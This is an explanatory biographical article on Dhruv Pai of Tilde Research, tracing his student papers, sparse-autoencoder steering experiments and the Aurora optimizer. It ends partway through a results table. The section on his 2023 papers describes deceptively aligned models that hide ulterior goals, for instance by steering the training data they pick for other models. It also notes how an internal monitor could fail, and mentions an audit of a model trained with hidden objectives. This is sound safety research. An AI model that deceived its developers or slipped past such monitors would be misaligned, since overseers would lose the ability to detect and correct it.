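# Dhruv Pai, Co-founder and CEO of Tilde Research

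## Education and research before Tilde

Dhruv Pai studied mathematics and computer science at Stanford University, where he co-wrote two early papers on catching AI models that deceive their makers. In 2024 he co-founded Tilde Research, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, where he is chief executive. The company describes its field as mechanistic interpretability (studying how AI models work inside) and model architectures (designing new models).

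Pai's work bears on two disputes among researchers. One is whether sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for looking inside models, do better than simpler methods. Tilde tried them on a company's coding problem. The other is whether understanding a model's insides helps anyone build a better model. Tilde's later work on optimizers, the rules that adjust a model during training, is based on the view that it does.

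### Interpretability, sparse autoencoders and steering

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, runs on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, but they usually cannot explain how the network does it. Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs, and mechanistic interpretability seeks the actual mechanisms. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that people understand a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, or to control or improve it. These mechanisms can be strange. One small network learned to add numbers on a clock face using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, and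 researchers worked this out only afterward.

An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at a given layer while it processes an input. In a large model, that list has thousands of entries, one for each unit, or neuron, in the layer. Working out what each neuron stands for is difficult because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fired both for foxes' faces and for the fronts of cars. Sharkey and colleagues report that such mixed responses occur in brains as well as in artificial networks. A direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons, may be a better unit to interpret than a single neuron.

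A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes an activation x and computes two things:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line uses a grid of weights W_enc and a list of offsets b_enc to turn x into a new, usually much longer list, f. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second line uses f to build x̂, an approximation of the original activation. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and the entries of f give the strength of each feature in the activation. Training keeps x̂ close to x and f mostly zeros, commonly by minimizing ‖x − x̂‖² + c‖f‖₁, where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the entries of f and c sets how heavily that sum is penalized. Without this penalty, the SAE could copy its input perfectly and researchers would learn nothing from it.

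Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the SAE has three features, pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation x = (3, 4), the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives 3, 4 and 5. It then adds offsets of −4, −4 and 0 to get −1, 0 and 5, and ReLU turns these into f = (0, 0, 5). The decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 5 and recovers (3, 4) exactly, so one feature now accounts for both numbers. If that feature turns out to be strong mainly on text about tax law, a researcher may label it "tax law". The label is a human judgment, and nothing in the training forces a feature to match a human concept.

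Steering uses a direction to change what the model does. While the model runs, a researcher replaces the activation x with x + αd, where d is the direction and α sets the size and sign of the change. With d = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, the activation (3, 4) becomes (6, 8), which doubles the feature; α = −5 gives (0, 0) and removes it. The later layers then use the altered activation. An SAE is one source of d, but others take less compute, and much of the argument over SAEs starts from that difference.

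Ambitions for interpretability have come down somewhat since Pai entered the field. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress empirically.

### School and Stanford

Pai did machine learning research before university. According to *Science Fair Winners*, a school newsletter from spring 2021, he won the computer science category of a science fair as a high-school junior. The entry tags NASA Harvest, NASA's program on agriculture and food supply. CASEL's *Dhruv Pai*, a speaker biography from before his last year of high school, says he applied machine learning to satellite images of crops to study how the pandemic was disrupting food supplies. The biography does not mention NASA Harvest, but it may describe the same work, since the subject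 and date are consistent.

A later profile from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, Sanmi Koyejo's laboratory, describes Pai as a sophomore in mathematics and computer science who had already worked in machine learning labs at Harvard, NASA Harvest and the drug company Regeneron. It does not give the years or describe his work at Harvard or Regeneron. At Stanford he was working with the doctoral student Rylan Schaeffer and with Andres Carranza on mechanistic interpretability and on learning dynamics, the study of how a network changes as it trains. He particularly enjoyed toy models, networks small enough to analyze closely, in which researchers try to reproduce puzzling effects.

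The profile is undated, but in *About me* Pai places October 2023 in the fall quarter of his sophomore year, so he started at Stanford in 2022 and the profile dates from the 2023–24 academic year. On his own page, he wrote that he was working toward a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science and had not decided whether mathematics would be a second major or a minor. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research now lists Pai and Carranza among its undergraduate alumni, meaning that they have left the lab. The list doesn't include degrees, so it doesn't show whether Pai finished his.

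Pai says he works on AI because he believes that humanity is near a turning point, that technology will decide the outcome, and that AI will probably play an important part. He hopes to "contribute in some small way". He credits effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem* with influencing his thinking, but says he had many of these thoughts before he encountered either. His interests include interpretability, AI safety, robustness, information theory and neuroscience-inspired deep learning. He does not explain why he took up interpretability in particular, though his papers give a better idea of how he came to it.

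### Two proposals for catching a deceptive model

The first two papers came out in July 2023, the summer after his first year. Both were for a workshop on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers fool models and how to stop them. Pai shared equal authorship with Carranza, Schaeffer and Arnuv Tandon, and Koyejo was also an author. Carranza is listed first on one paper and Pai on the other, but the papers don't show who contributed which ideas.

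In *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, Carranza, Pai and colleagues (2023) considered the case in which the attacker is the model itself rather than a person outside it. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves reasonably on the surface while secretly changing its behavior for reasons of its own. A fixed set of test questions may miss this because the answers can all look ordinary. The authors therefore called for monitoring models throughout their lives, starting with the training data. Models already write and select training data for other models, and a model with an ulterior goal could pursue it through the examples it chooses. The authors knew of no method for checking data for this.

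They had a similar worry about training itself. One model often grades another's answers during training, and researchers can also edit a model's weights directly to correct individual facts. They suggested that a few harmless edits, such as updating the US president and the world chess champion, might combine to change the model's behavior in a way nobody wanted, but they did not demonstrate this.

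Their most developed proposal is to monitor the model's internals. It builds on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's question of how to tell whether a network produced an answer for the normal reasons. Two networks can give the same answers to the same questions through different internal processes. A monitor would learn what normal processing looks like and flag departures from it, without training on examples of deception. Carranza and colleagues suggested examining the spread of activations within a layer, how clusters of activations change from layer to layer, and circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a task.

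The authors submitted the paper as a "Blue Sky" piece, and it contains no experiments. They acknowledged that the idea of "permissible" processing badly needed sharpening and that nobody knew how to define useful probability distributions over circuits. The monitor also catches deception only if deception is unusual. If a model was already deceiving people while the monitor was learning what is normal, that deception would count as normal too. An honest model might also set off the alarm when it meets a new kind of problem.

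In *FACADE* (2023), Pai, Carranza and colleagues sketched how a monitor could detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Researchers who studied circuits had mostly started with a known property, such as curves in an image, and then looked for the circuit that detects it. A defender seldom knows in advance which property an attacker will exploit, so Pai and colleagues wanted a method that does not start from a known property.

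The method would begin by sorting activations from the middle of the network into clusters called pseudoclasses. It would use DP-means, an algorithm that determines the number of clusters automatically. DP-means minimizes Σ‖x − μ‖² + λK, the sum of the squared distances between each activation x and its cluster's center μ, plus a penalty λ for each of the K clusters. A small λ gives many fine clusters, and a large one gives a few coarse ones. Next, an automated search would find the circuits that form and transmit each pseudoclass. Researchers would then measure how the pseudoclass's shape, including its radius and number of dimensions, changes as it moves through a circuit, and build a probability distribution over circuits according to how much they change those shapes. A circuit that shrinks its pseudoclass far more than other circuits would be suspicious. Engineers could remove it or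 adjust its weights, and they could use a simple threshold to flag suspicious inputs while the model was in use. Researchers would repeat the whole procedure at different values of λ.

Pai and colleagues write in their abstract that the approach "demonstrates promising applications in real-world deployment settings", but nothing in the paper backs this up. They mention preliminary experiments to support the idea that networks form pseudoclasses, but give no data, and they never run the four steps on a network. None of the five papers in dblp's *Dhruv Pai*, a bibliography last updated in July 2024, includes a later test. Neither of the two 2023 papers uses SAEs. FACADE sorts whole activations into groups, whereas an SAE separates a single activation into features, so Pai changed methods when he later tested SAEs at Tilde.

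Sharkey and colleagues still listed real-time monitoring for unsafe cognition among the field's open problems in January 2025. There has been some progress with other tools. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which Marks and colleagues trained a model with hidden objectives and had four teams audit it blind. One team uncovered the objectives by inspecting SAE features and writing the opening of the model's replies for it. This result is encouraging for the 2023 program, but the experimenters had planted the objectives themselves, and a model trying to conceal its own goal could be harder to audit.

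### The papers of 2024

In 2024, Pai was a middle author on papers with longer author lists, and their subjects moved away from deception. The paper closest to FACADE is *Towards an Improved Understanding and Utilization of Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations*, on which he is third of thirteen authors. A network's activations for pictures of dogs, for example, form a cloud, or manifold. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) explains that manifold capacity measures how well such clouds pack together, with higher capacity meaning that fewer dimensions are needed to keep them separable. *Learning Efficient Coding of Natural Images with Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations* (2023) had turned this measure into a training objective for networks that learn from unlabeled images, and the resulting networks matched the best comparable methods at recognizing objects.

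In the 2024 paper, Schaeffer, Pai and their co-authors asked why the objective works. They found that it pulls different views of the same image together and spreads different images evenly apart, and they related this to measures from information theory. FACADE had proposed taking its measurements of radius and dimension from the theory behind the objective, and SueYeon Chung, who helped develop that theory, co-authored the 2024 paper. This interest in the geometry of activations is the clearest link between Pai's safety papers and his other papers. Researchers have since used manifold capacity to study how networks' representations change as they learn.

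"Bridging Associative Memory and Probabilistic Modeling", which lists Pai fourth of twelve authors, is more theoretical. An associative memory recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy by moving downhill on an energy function E(x), whose low points are the stored patterns. A probabilistic model gives each possible pattern a probability p(x). The two descriptions match if E(x) = −log p(x), up to a constant, because low energy then means high probability. The paper explores what each field could borrow from the other and uses the link to design new models of both kinds. "Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy" (2025) later introduced an energy function meant to recall stored patterns exactly while also creating new ones. Earlier functions had typically sacrificed one ability for the other.

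*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when models train on the output of earlier models, as future ones will when AI-written text fills the internet. Several groups had found that models degrade over such generations until they are useless, but those studies mostly assumed that each generation's output replaces the previous data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested what happens if the new data are added to the old. They trained small language models, of 9 million to 125 million weights, on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. Error rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Larger datasets alone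 did not explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large but wholly synthetic replacement set still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to data generated by the previous one. In the simplest case, replacement adds the same amount of error every round, so after n rounds the error is n times that of the first model. Under accumulation, round i adds only 1/i² as much, because the new noise is diluted in a dataset i times as large. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model.

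The evidence is weaker for images. In experiments with face generation, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. The paper also cites earlier work by Martínez and colleagues, who saw fast deterioration in a different image model even with accumulating data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the "real" stories used at the start of the language experiments, so those experiments began with synthetic text.

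Pai is ninth of fourteen authors on this paper, after two groups marked as equal contributors, which suggests a supporting role. ML Anthology lists this paper, the two from 2023 and the one on manifold capacity as workshop papers. By mid-2024, his published work on interpretability consisted of two untested proposals, and the papers he had co-authored that reported experiments were on other topics.

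## Founding Tilde and testing sparse autoencoders on a company's problem

At Tilde, Pai turned to testing interpretability methods on working language models. The company was founded in 2024, according to its profile on the job board Simplify. Tilde's event page and job advertisement don't name its founders or give Pai's title. In December 2024, he co-wrote a study with Ben Keigwin and Mason Wang, but its citation doesn't give their positions.

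### Funding and early aims

Tilde Research names the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, the mathematician Yufei Zhao, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as backers, but doesn't give an amount. *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates*, a page in Distill Intelligence's company-news directory, describes an $8 million seed round (an early sale of shares to investors) led by Khosla. It also lists Forgepoint Capital, Soma Capital, Timeless and Bain Capital Ventures as investors. The page needs some caution because it mixes in news about two unrelated businesses, the Latvian language company Tilde and Tilde.run, which makes software for running AI agents. However, it matches Tilde Research's own account of Khosla and the OpenAI and Anthropic researchers.

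Tilde called interpretability "the most important problem in the world" in its Built In directory entry, *Tilde*, which listed ten employees. Its job advertisement, *ML Researcher*, argued that understanding models could "unlock paradigm shifts in throughput, performance, and safety" (throughput is the amount of text a model can process in a given time). The company wanted to work on everything from the building blocks of a model's computation to the precise steering of its behavior. Simplify's profile describes tools for guiding a model's features while customers are using it. Pai's student papers had proposed interpretability as a defense against deceptive models, and Tilde now also offered it as a way to make models work better. The company wrote these statements, and it is unclear how much of the wording is Pai's.

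Tilde also built Activault, a system for storing the activations used to train SAEs. Training an SAE takes an enormous number of them. Recomputing them for every training run wastes computation, and saving them on local disks is expensive, so Activault saves them in S3 storage, the cheap remote file storage that Amazon and other companies rent out. It runs text through a model, packs the activations into large files with the text that produced them, and uploads the files while the model keeps running. During SAE training, a second program keeps two files in memory and downloads the next ones in the background so that downloads don't hold up training.

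Tilde Research claims on *Activault*'s code page that the system cuts the cost of managing activations by a factor of four to eight. The page compares the options in a table of ticks and crosses but gives no measurements to support that figure. One sample file, from a Llama model with 70 billion weights, has 8,192 numbers for each of about 65,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At two bytes per number, storing a single layer's activations for a billion tokens would take about 16 terabytes. Tilde warns that careless users can run up large bills, particularly if their processors and storage are in different regions and the storage company charges for moving data out.

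### The Benchify experiment

In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on a problem that the start-up Benchify already had. Benchify checks software by running it on thousands of generated inputs and reporting any that make it misbehave, a technique called fuzz testing. It used a language model to write some of these tests, but the model kept including regular expressions, or regexes, although Benchify wanted none. A regex is a compact pattern for matching text. For example, `[0-9]{5}` matches any five digits in a row.

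Prompting had apparently worked for Benchify's other rules, but when the company put more emphasis on regexes in the instructions, the model stopped following some of them. Benchify had also tried using a second model to rewrite the answers, and had given up on that too.

Adam Karvonen spotted the problem and expected that interpretability could solve it. He was then an independent consultant, not a Tilde employee, and had already worked on widely used software for training and evaluating SAEs. His CV marks his name and Pai's with asterisks in the author list, which usually means equal contribution, though the CV doesn't explain them. Karvonen therefore seems to have had the idea of using SAEs for Benchify, with Pai as a main partner in carrying it out.

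The method detects when the model is about to write a regex and steers it away. As the model processes each token, the program uses part of the SAE's encoder to compute the strength of a few regex-related features at one layer. It shifts the activation along a feature's direction only if that feature's strength is positive, and by a corresponding amount. Evaluating only these features takes less compute than running the whole SAE.

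The earlier two-number example, in which subtracting (3, 4) removed the feature (0.6, 0.8), shows why the condition matters. That feature's strength is zero on the activation (4, −3), so a conditional method leaves the activation unchanged. A constant method would still subtract (3, 4), turning the activation into (1, −7). In a real model, unnecessary changes like this could damage code that had nothing to do with regexes.

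The team compared several ways of steering. One applied the SAE direction constantly, and others applied it only when the feature was active, judged token by token or for the whole input. The alternatives to SAEs were contrastive activation addition and linear probes. Contrastive activation addition typically finds a direction by subtracting the average activation on examples without the behavior from the average on examples with it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples which direction best separates the two groups. Both methods need someone to collect or generate examples. An SAE learns its features without labels, but a researcher still has to find the right ones among thousands. The Sieve code lists the chosen features by number, and one of its scripts compares SAE features, contrastive directions and probes at detecting regexes.

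For the version of Google's Gemma with about 2 billion weights, the team used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. The example in the code uses an SAE at layer 8 with about 16,000 features, an average of 71 of which are active at once. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs on activations from layers 8, 10 and 12, using a billion tokens of Python code and instructions about code. The training took about nine hours on an A100, a graphics processor common in AI research.

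The team generated 200 outputs per method for each evaluation and varied the steering strength. They used another language model to judge the quality of the code, and they ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on the steered models. These checks should have revealed whether a method removed regexes by making the model worse overall.

Tilde Research's *Sieve*, the project's code page, claims "Pareto dominance" for the SAE methods and shows it as curves for each model. This means that for a given level of regex use, the SAE methods kept the code at least as good as competing methods did, and in some cases better. Small gaps between such curves would mean little with 200 outputs. If 10% of them contained regexes, for example, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus four percentage points. Karvonen describes the result as "convincingly beating baseline methods".

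### Simpler ways to avoid regexes

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher who has worked extensively on SAEs, wrote that if the result held up, it was the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice. He called it a big milestone for the field. Researchers had mostly tested SAEs on problems they had chosen themselves, which is easier than solving a problem a company already has because they can pick one that suits the tool.

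Marks thought two things explained the result. One was that good training data for a regex detector was hard to get, which hurt the probes. He had long argued that interpretability would be most useful where good training data was scarce, but he was surprised that this was true of regexes. He thought making the examples was tricky and annoying but not fundamentally difficult, and he guessed that someone skilled at generating data could train a probe that beat the SAE. He saw about a 30% chance that the probes had done poorly merely through bad luck.

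SAE steering also disturbed the rest of the output less than the alternatives did. This surprised Marks more, because steering often has side effects and a written instruction can be very specific. The models seemed to struggle with the length and complexity of Benchify's instructions. Marks expected larger models to follow such instructions better, so this problem might disappear without interpretability. He wanted independent checks of whether simple prompt changes really failed and whether better training data would make the probes work.

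Other researchers proposed methods that didn't involve the model's internals. Arthur Conmy, one of the creators of Gemma Scope, suggested checking for regexes every hundred tokens or so. If the program found one, it would rewind about a hundred tokens, insert a comment such as "Don't use regex here" into the code, and let the model continue.

Pai replied on December 2, 2024 that this was "a reasonable baseline", but that resampling was expensive and such a comment was difficult to insert usefully. The team had tried repeating the instruction just before the model began to write, without improvement. He called this very circumstantial evidence, though he saw no principled reason why repeating the instruction should work much worse than Conmy's proposal. However, Conmy's comment would appear right after the model used a regex, while a reminder at the start has to work for everything that follows.

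The objection about extra computation is also weaker than it looks. Language models can store their calculations for earlier tokens, so after rewinding, a model needs to redo only the last stretch. A stronger defense, raised in the later discussion, is that by the time a model writes a regex, it has often already written code that relies on using one. For instance, it may have skipped importing the modules that another solution would need. Going back a hundred tokens might not be far enough, and the program might have to regenerate a whole block of code.

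Rejection sampling does this: the program generates an answer, checks it for regexes, and tries again if it finds any. If each attempt breaks a rule with probability q, the average number of attempts per acceptable answer is 1/(1 − q). If the model breaks a rule 10% of the time, the average is 1/0.9, or about 1.11 attempts, so the extra attempts are hardly worth avoiding.

The number of attempts needed grows quickly with the number of rules. With twenty rules, each broken independently 10% of the time, an attempt satisfies all of them with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so it takes about 8.2 attempts on average. If steering reduced each failure rate to 1%, the average would fall to about 1.2. This is a reasonable argument for steering, but it assumes that steering against twenty behaviors at once wouldn't damage the output, and Sieve tested only one. It also assumes that the failures are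 independent, and fewer retries are needed if the same answers tend to break several rules.

Benchify's case looks more like the single-rule case, since its prompt handled the other rules. The choice between rejection sampling and steering then depends on how often the model used a regex. Rejection sampling would need two attempts on average if half the answers contained one, but ten if 90% did, which would make steering much more attractive.

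Karvonen conceded that rejection sampling was a strong baseline the team hadn't considered, and he suspected it would do well. This is a serious gap in a study whose title says that SAEs beat baselines. Sieve compared SAEs with other ways of steering and with Benchify's failed prompts, but not with rejection sampling, the obvious method when a simple program can check the rule. The team said it was looking for tasks in which matching text could not measure success, because steering was more likely to be practical there. That is sensible, since a program can find a regex far more easily than a condescending tone.

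Benchify didn't deploy the method, so it never had to work for paying customers. It remained a case study because the company was giving priority to parts of its system unrelated to machine learning. The demonstration also used Transformers, a popular research library that generates text more slowly than the software companies normally use, so someone would have had to adapt it. The problem was real, though. In another product, Benchify repairs AI-written code partly with non-AI techniques because it considers many of the bugs hard for AI to fix.

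### Later evidence on sparse autoencoders

At first, Sieve stood out as a success. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reviewed earlier applications and listed the regex work among the cases where SAEs seemed to be the best available method. It also cautioned that these studies each examined a single example and that their baselines varied.

SAEs did worse on AxBench, a broader benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced early in 2025. It measures how well methods can detect a concept in a model's activations and steer the model toward it. In tests on Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. Simple methods, such as taking the difference between average activations, detected concepts best. SAEs were not competitive at either task. These results don't directly contradict Sieve's,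 because AxBench's steering task is to bring in a concept, which is easy to request in a prompt, whereas Benchify needed to keep one out after its prompts had failed.

Researchers at Google DeepMind also lost confidence in SAEs. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Conmy and Neel Nanda, under whom Karvonen had done interpretability research, reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. They deprioritized the research and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They did find SAEs fairly helpful for debugging poor datasets, where the features can expose misleading patterns, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that linear probes could expose such patterns too.

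Something similar happened with the hidden-objectives exercise by Marks and colleagues, which one team had solved with the help of SAE features. A researcher from that project later said that semantic search, which looks for text by meaning, was a good baseline for the same task. He concluded from results like these that a success for SAEs is less impressive if a simple method would also have succeeded, and that interpretability beats simple methods on fewer tasks than researchers had thought. Both conclusions apply to Sieve until someone runs the rejection-sampling comparison.

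In December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues described their team's new approach as "pragmatic interpretability". They would try to solve problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well and where their skills gave them an advantage. Sieve had done something similar a year earlier, by starting with Benchify's problem and measuring whether the method helped. But a pragmatic team has no particular reason to prefer an SAE if a retry works just as well.

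Some of the poor results for SAEs may have come from bad choices of feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguished input features, which are active when a concept appears in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes, and found that few features were both. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output nearly tripled SAE steering scores on AxBench. At layer 31, SAEs scored higher than the other methods that work on activations, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best method's score.

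Researchers later improved on this by choosing features by how much they change the model's probabilities for the next token, which raised steering scores by about another 53% across three models. Among the features chosen this way, those that people found easier to interpret were no better for steering. This counts against the idea that people can control a model by finding a feature they understand and turning it down. A feature labeled "regular expressions" may detect them well but give little control over whether the model writes them, so engineers would have to test detection and control separately.

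Prompting was still hard to beat where it could be used. dlouapre made a Llama model preoccupied with the Eiffel Tower and found that SAE steering worked better than AxBench had suggested, but not as well as a direct instruction in the system prompt. Steering several Eiffel Tower features at once worked only slightly better than steering one good feature.

Goodfire, another applied interpretability company, defended SAEs differently. It argued that researchers had mostly tested them on clean classification tasks, with plenty of good labels and little difference between training data and real use, and that SAEs may help with real problems, which are often messier. Its example was detecting personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten. The argument is consistent with Marks's explanation that the probes in Sieve suffered from a lack of good data, although Goodfire had a commercial interest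 in making it. Goodfire had also promoted steering with features as more powerful than prompting, but in February 2026 it added a note to *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* saying that it had deprecated its SAE demo and the interface developers used to access it.

The most favorable later result for SAEs came in May 2026, when Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited AxBench in *Steering LLMs?* They found that with a better way of choosing and labeling features, SAEs could outperform simple baselines and came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. They called their work a partial rebuttal, and it does show that the original comparison underestimated SAEs. But their procedure needs labeled examples to find the right features. Anyone who has such examples could also train a probe or fine-tune the model, and at Benchify, SAEs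 were supposed to help because good examples were hard to get.

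## From interpreting models to designing them

After Sieve, Tilde's published work turned from SAEs to model components, such as attention mechanisms, and the optimizers used to train models. The company explained why in a position piece. Distill Intelligence's one-line summary of the piece is that understanding models mechanistically makes new architectures and capabilities possible. The reasoning is presumably that engineers who know which part of a network is failing, and why, can repair it instead of trying one design after another. The summary gives no date or signatories, so it is evidence of the company's view rather than Pai's own.

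Goodfire made a similar move. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the company's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath discuss its shift from SAEs to the geometry of activations and its new research program, Intentional Design, whose aims include reducing hallucinations.

### Sparse attention and mixtures of experts

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposes a method that needs less computation. It combines compressed versions of earlier blocks of text, full detail for a few selected blocks, and a sliding window over the most recent tokens. DeepSeek's researchers got part of the idea from plotting the attention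 scores of a model with 27 billion weights. Neighboring tokens tended to have similar scores, so the researchers decided to select whole blocks instead of single tokens. This is a good example of what Tilde's position piece describes, though the work isn't Tilde's.

Tilde wrote *NSA*, a fast implementation of the method, and studied how the method behaves in a blog post, "Sparsity is Cool". According to Distill Intelligence, the study found new attention patterns, better performance and hidden attention sinks. A sink is a token, often one of the first in a text, that receives far more attention than its content warrants. Sinks arise because attention weights must add up to one, even when no token is useful to attend to. *VideoNSA* (2025), which applied sparse attention to video, takes its definition of a sink from a work cited as "Pai et al., 2025a". This is probably the Tilde study, which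 would make Pai its first author and date it to October 2025 or earlier. In the video model, the selected blocks produced very few sinks, while the sliding window produced peaks at regular intervals.

MoMoE is Tilde's open-source code for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Distill Intelligence reports that, compared with existing code, MoMoE has up to 70% higher throughput when the model is in use and 20% higher in training, and uses up to 90% less memory. Distill Intelligence gives no authors, date or test conditions for these figures.

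### How Muon can leave neurons without updates

Tilde's most detailed case for designing models from a diagnosis is Aurora, an optimizer it announced on its blog in May 2026. The full paper, *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026), followed on June 26. Alec Dewulf is the first author and the contact for questions, and the other authors besides Pai are Li Yang, Ashley Zhang and Ben Keigwin, who had also worked on Sieve. The paper lists Pai's affiliation as Tilde but doesn't give job titles.

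Aurora is a repair to Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan introduced in 2024 and that several developers now use for very large models. At each training step, a program computes a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the error. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M, called the momentum, and factors it as

M = UΣVᵀ

U and V each have orthonormal columns, meaning the columns are perpendicular to each other and have length one. Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts along each direction. Muon discards Σ and changes the weights by −ηUVᵀ, where η is the learning rate. UVᵀ is the nearest matrix to M whose singular values all equal one. For example, if M has singular values of 10 and 0.1, using M would put nearly all the change into one direction, whereas Muon changes the weights equally along both.

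The trouble occurs in the layers between the attention layers. Two matrices, the up and gate projections, carry activations into such a layer, and each has one row for every neuron. The output of neuron i is

hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x)

where x is the incoming activation, gᵢ and uᵢ are the neuron's rows in the two matrices, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. No other rows affect this neuron. If its own rows barely change, it stops learning, however well the rest of the layer is doing.

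These matrices are usually tall, with more rows (m) than columns (n). UVᵀ then has n columns of length one, so the squares of its entries add up to n, but Muon doesn't control how that total is divided among the rows. For example, a 4×2 update with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0) has orthonormal columns, as Muon requires, but two of the four neurons get no update. An update with rows (1/√2, 0), (0, 1/√2), (1/√2, 0) and (0, 1/√2) also has orthonormal columns, and it updates all four neurons equally. Square matrices don't have this problem, because when their columns are orthonormal, every row has length one too.

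When the rows of the momentum matrix M are uneven in length, Muon's updates tend to be uneven too. Dewulf and colleagues prove that if a row of M has length at most ε, the squared length of that row in the update is at most ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of M. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the limit is 0.0001, while an equal share would be 0.25 in a matrix with four times as many rows as columns. This can create a feedback loop in which a neuron with small gradients gets small updates, contributes less to the output, and so keeps getting small gradients. In Tilde's training runs with Muon, the neurons split into two groups, one receiving about an equal share of the update and the other almost none. The split changed little after the first part of training.

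### Aurora's equal rows

An earlier optimizer, NorMuon, rescales the rows of Muon's update to even them out, but this disturbs the columns. Suppose Muon's update has three rows of (1/√3, 0) and one of (0, 1). Giving every row a squared length of 1/2 changes the squared lengths of the columns from 1 and 1 to 3/2 and 1/2. The update is now larger in one direction than the other, which Muon is supposed to prevent.

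Dewulf and colleagues had evidence that such distortions matter. Computing UVᵀ exactly is slow, so programs approximate it. In tests on models with 340 million weights, a common five-step approximation gave a validation loss (the error on text kept out of training) of 2.607. A more accurate twelve-step method gave 2.583, and near-exact computation gave 2.577.

Aurora therefore requires even rows and orthonormal columns together. Leaving the learning rate aside, it looks for the update U that maximizes Tr(GᵀU), a measure of agreement with the gradient G, under two conditions:

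UᵀU = I and ‖Uᵢ‖² = n/m for every row i

The value n/m is the only one possible, since m equal rows have to share a total of n.

Aurora enforces the two conditions in turn. It scales the rows to equal lengths, then finds the nearest matrix with orthonormal columns, and repeats both steps two or three times. It applies each row correction only partly so that the process settles. Suppose the momentum has rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). Muon leaves this almost unchanged, so two neurons get updates a hundredth the size of the others'. Scaling the rows gives (1/√2, 0), (0, 1/√2), (1/√2, 0) and (0, 1/√2), which is the even update from before, and its columns need no correction. A row of exact zeros would stay at zero because it has no direction to scale.

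The alternation can also get stuck. With three rows of (1/√3, 0) and one of (0, 1), correcting the columns brings back the uneven rows each time. The convergence proof therefore covers only starting points close to a well-behaved solution. Real momentum matrices are less tidy, and on ones from a training run with 1.1 billion weights, Aurora satisfied both conditions very accurately after three rounds. The team also derived a slower version, Riemannian-Aurora, that handles both conditions together and follows the gradient more closely. It compares every neuron in a layer with every other, which takes too much computation for anything but checking Aurora's answers.

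The extra rounds slow training. On a single processor, two rounds cut the 1.1-billion-weight model's speed from 23,400 to 17,700 tokens per second. On eight processors, which can do much of the extra work while they exchange gradients, the slowdown was under 1%.

### What the tests found

Tilde trained models of 340 million and 1.1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each and gave them eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. It compared Aurora with Muon, NorMuon and U-NorMuon, a variant of its own that rescales the rows of tall matrices only. At the smaller size, Aurora averaged 46.4% and Muon 45.6%. The results at 1.1 billion weights were:

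| Optimizer | MMLU | Average of the other seven tests | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 29.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |
| NorMuon | 30.1 | 58.7 | 55.1 |
| U-NorMuon | 29.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Aurora | 38.8 | 59.8 | 57.2 |

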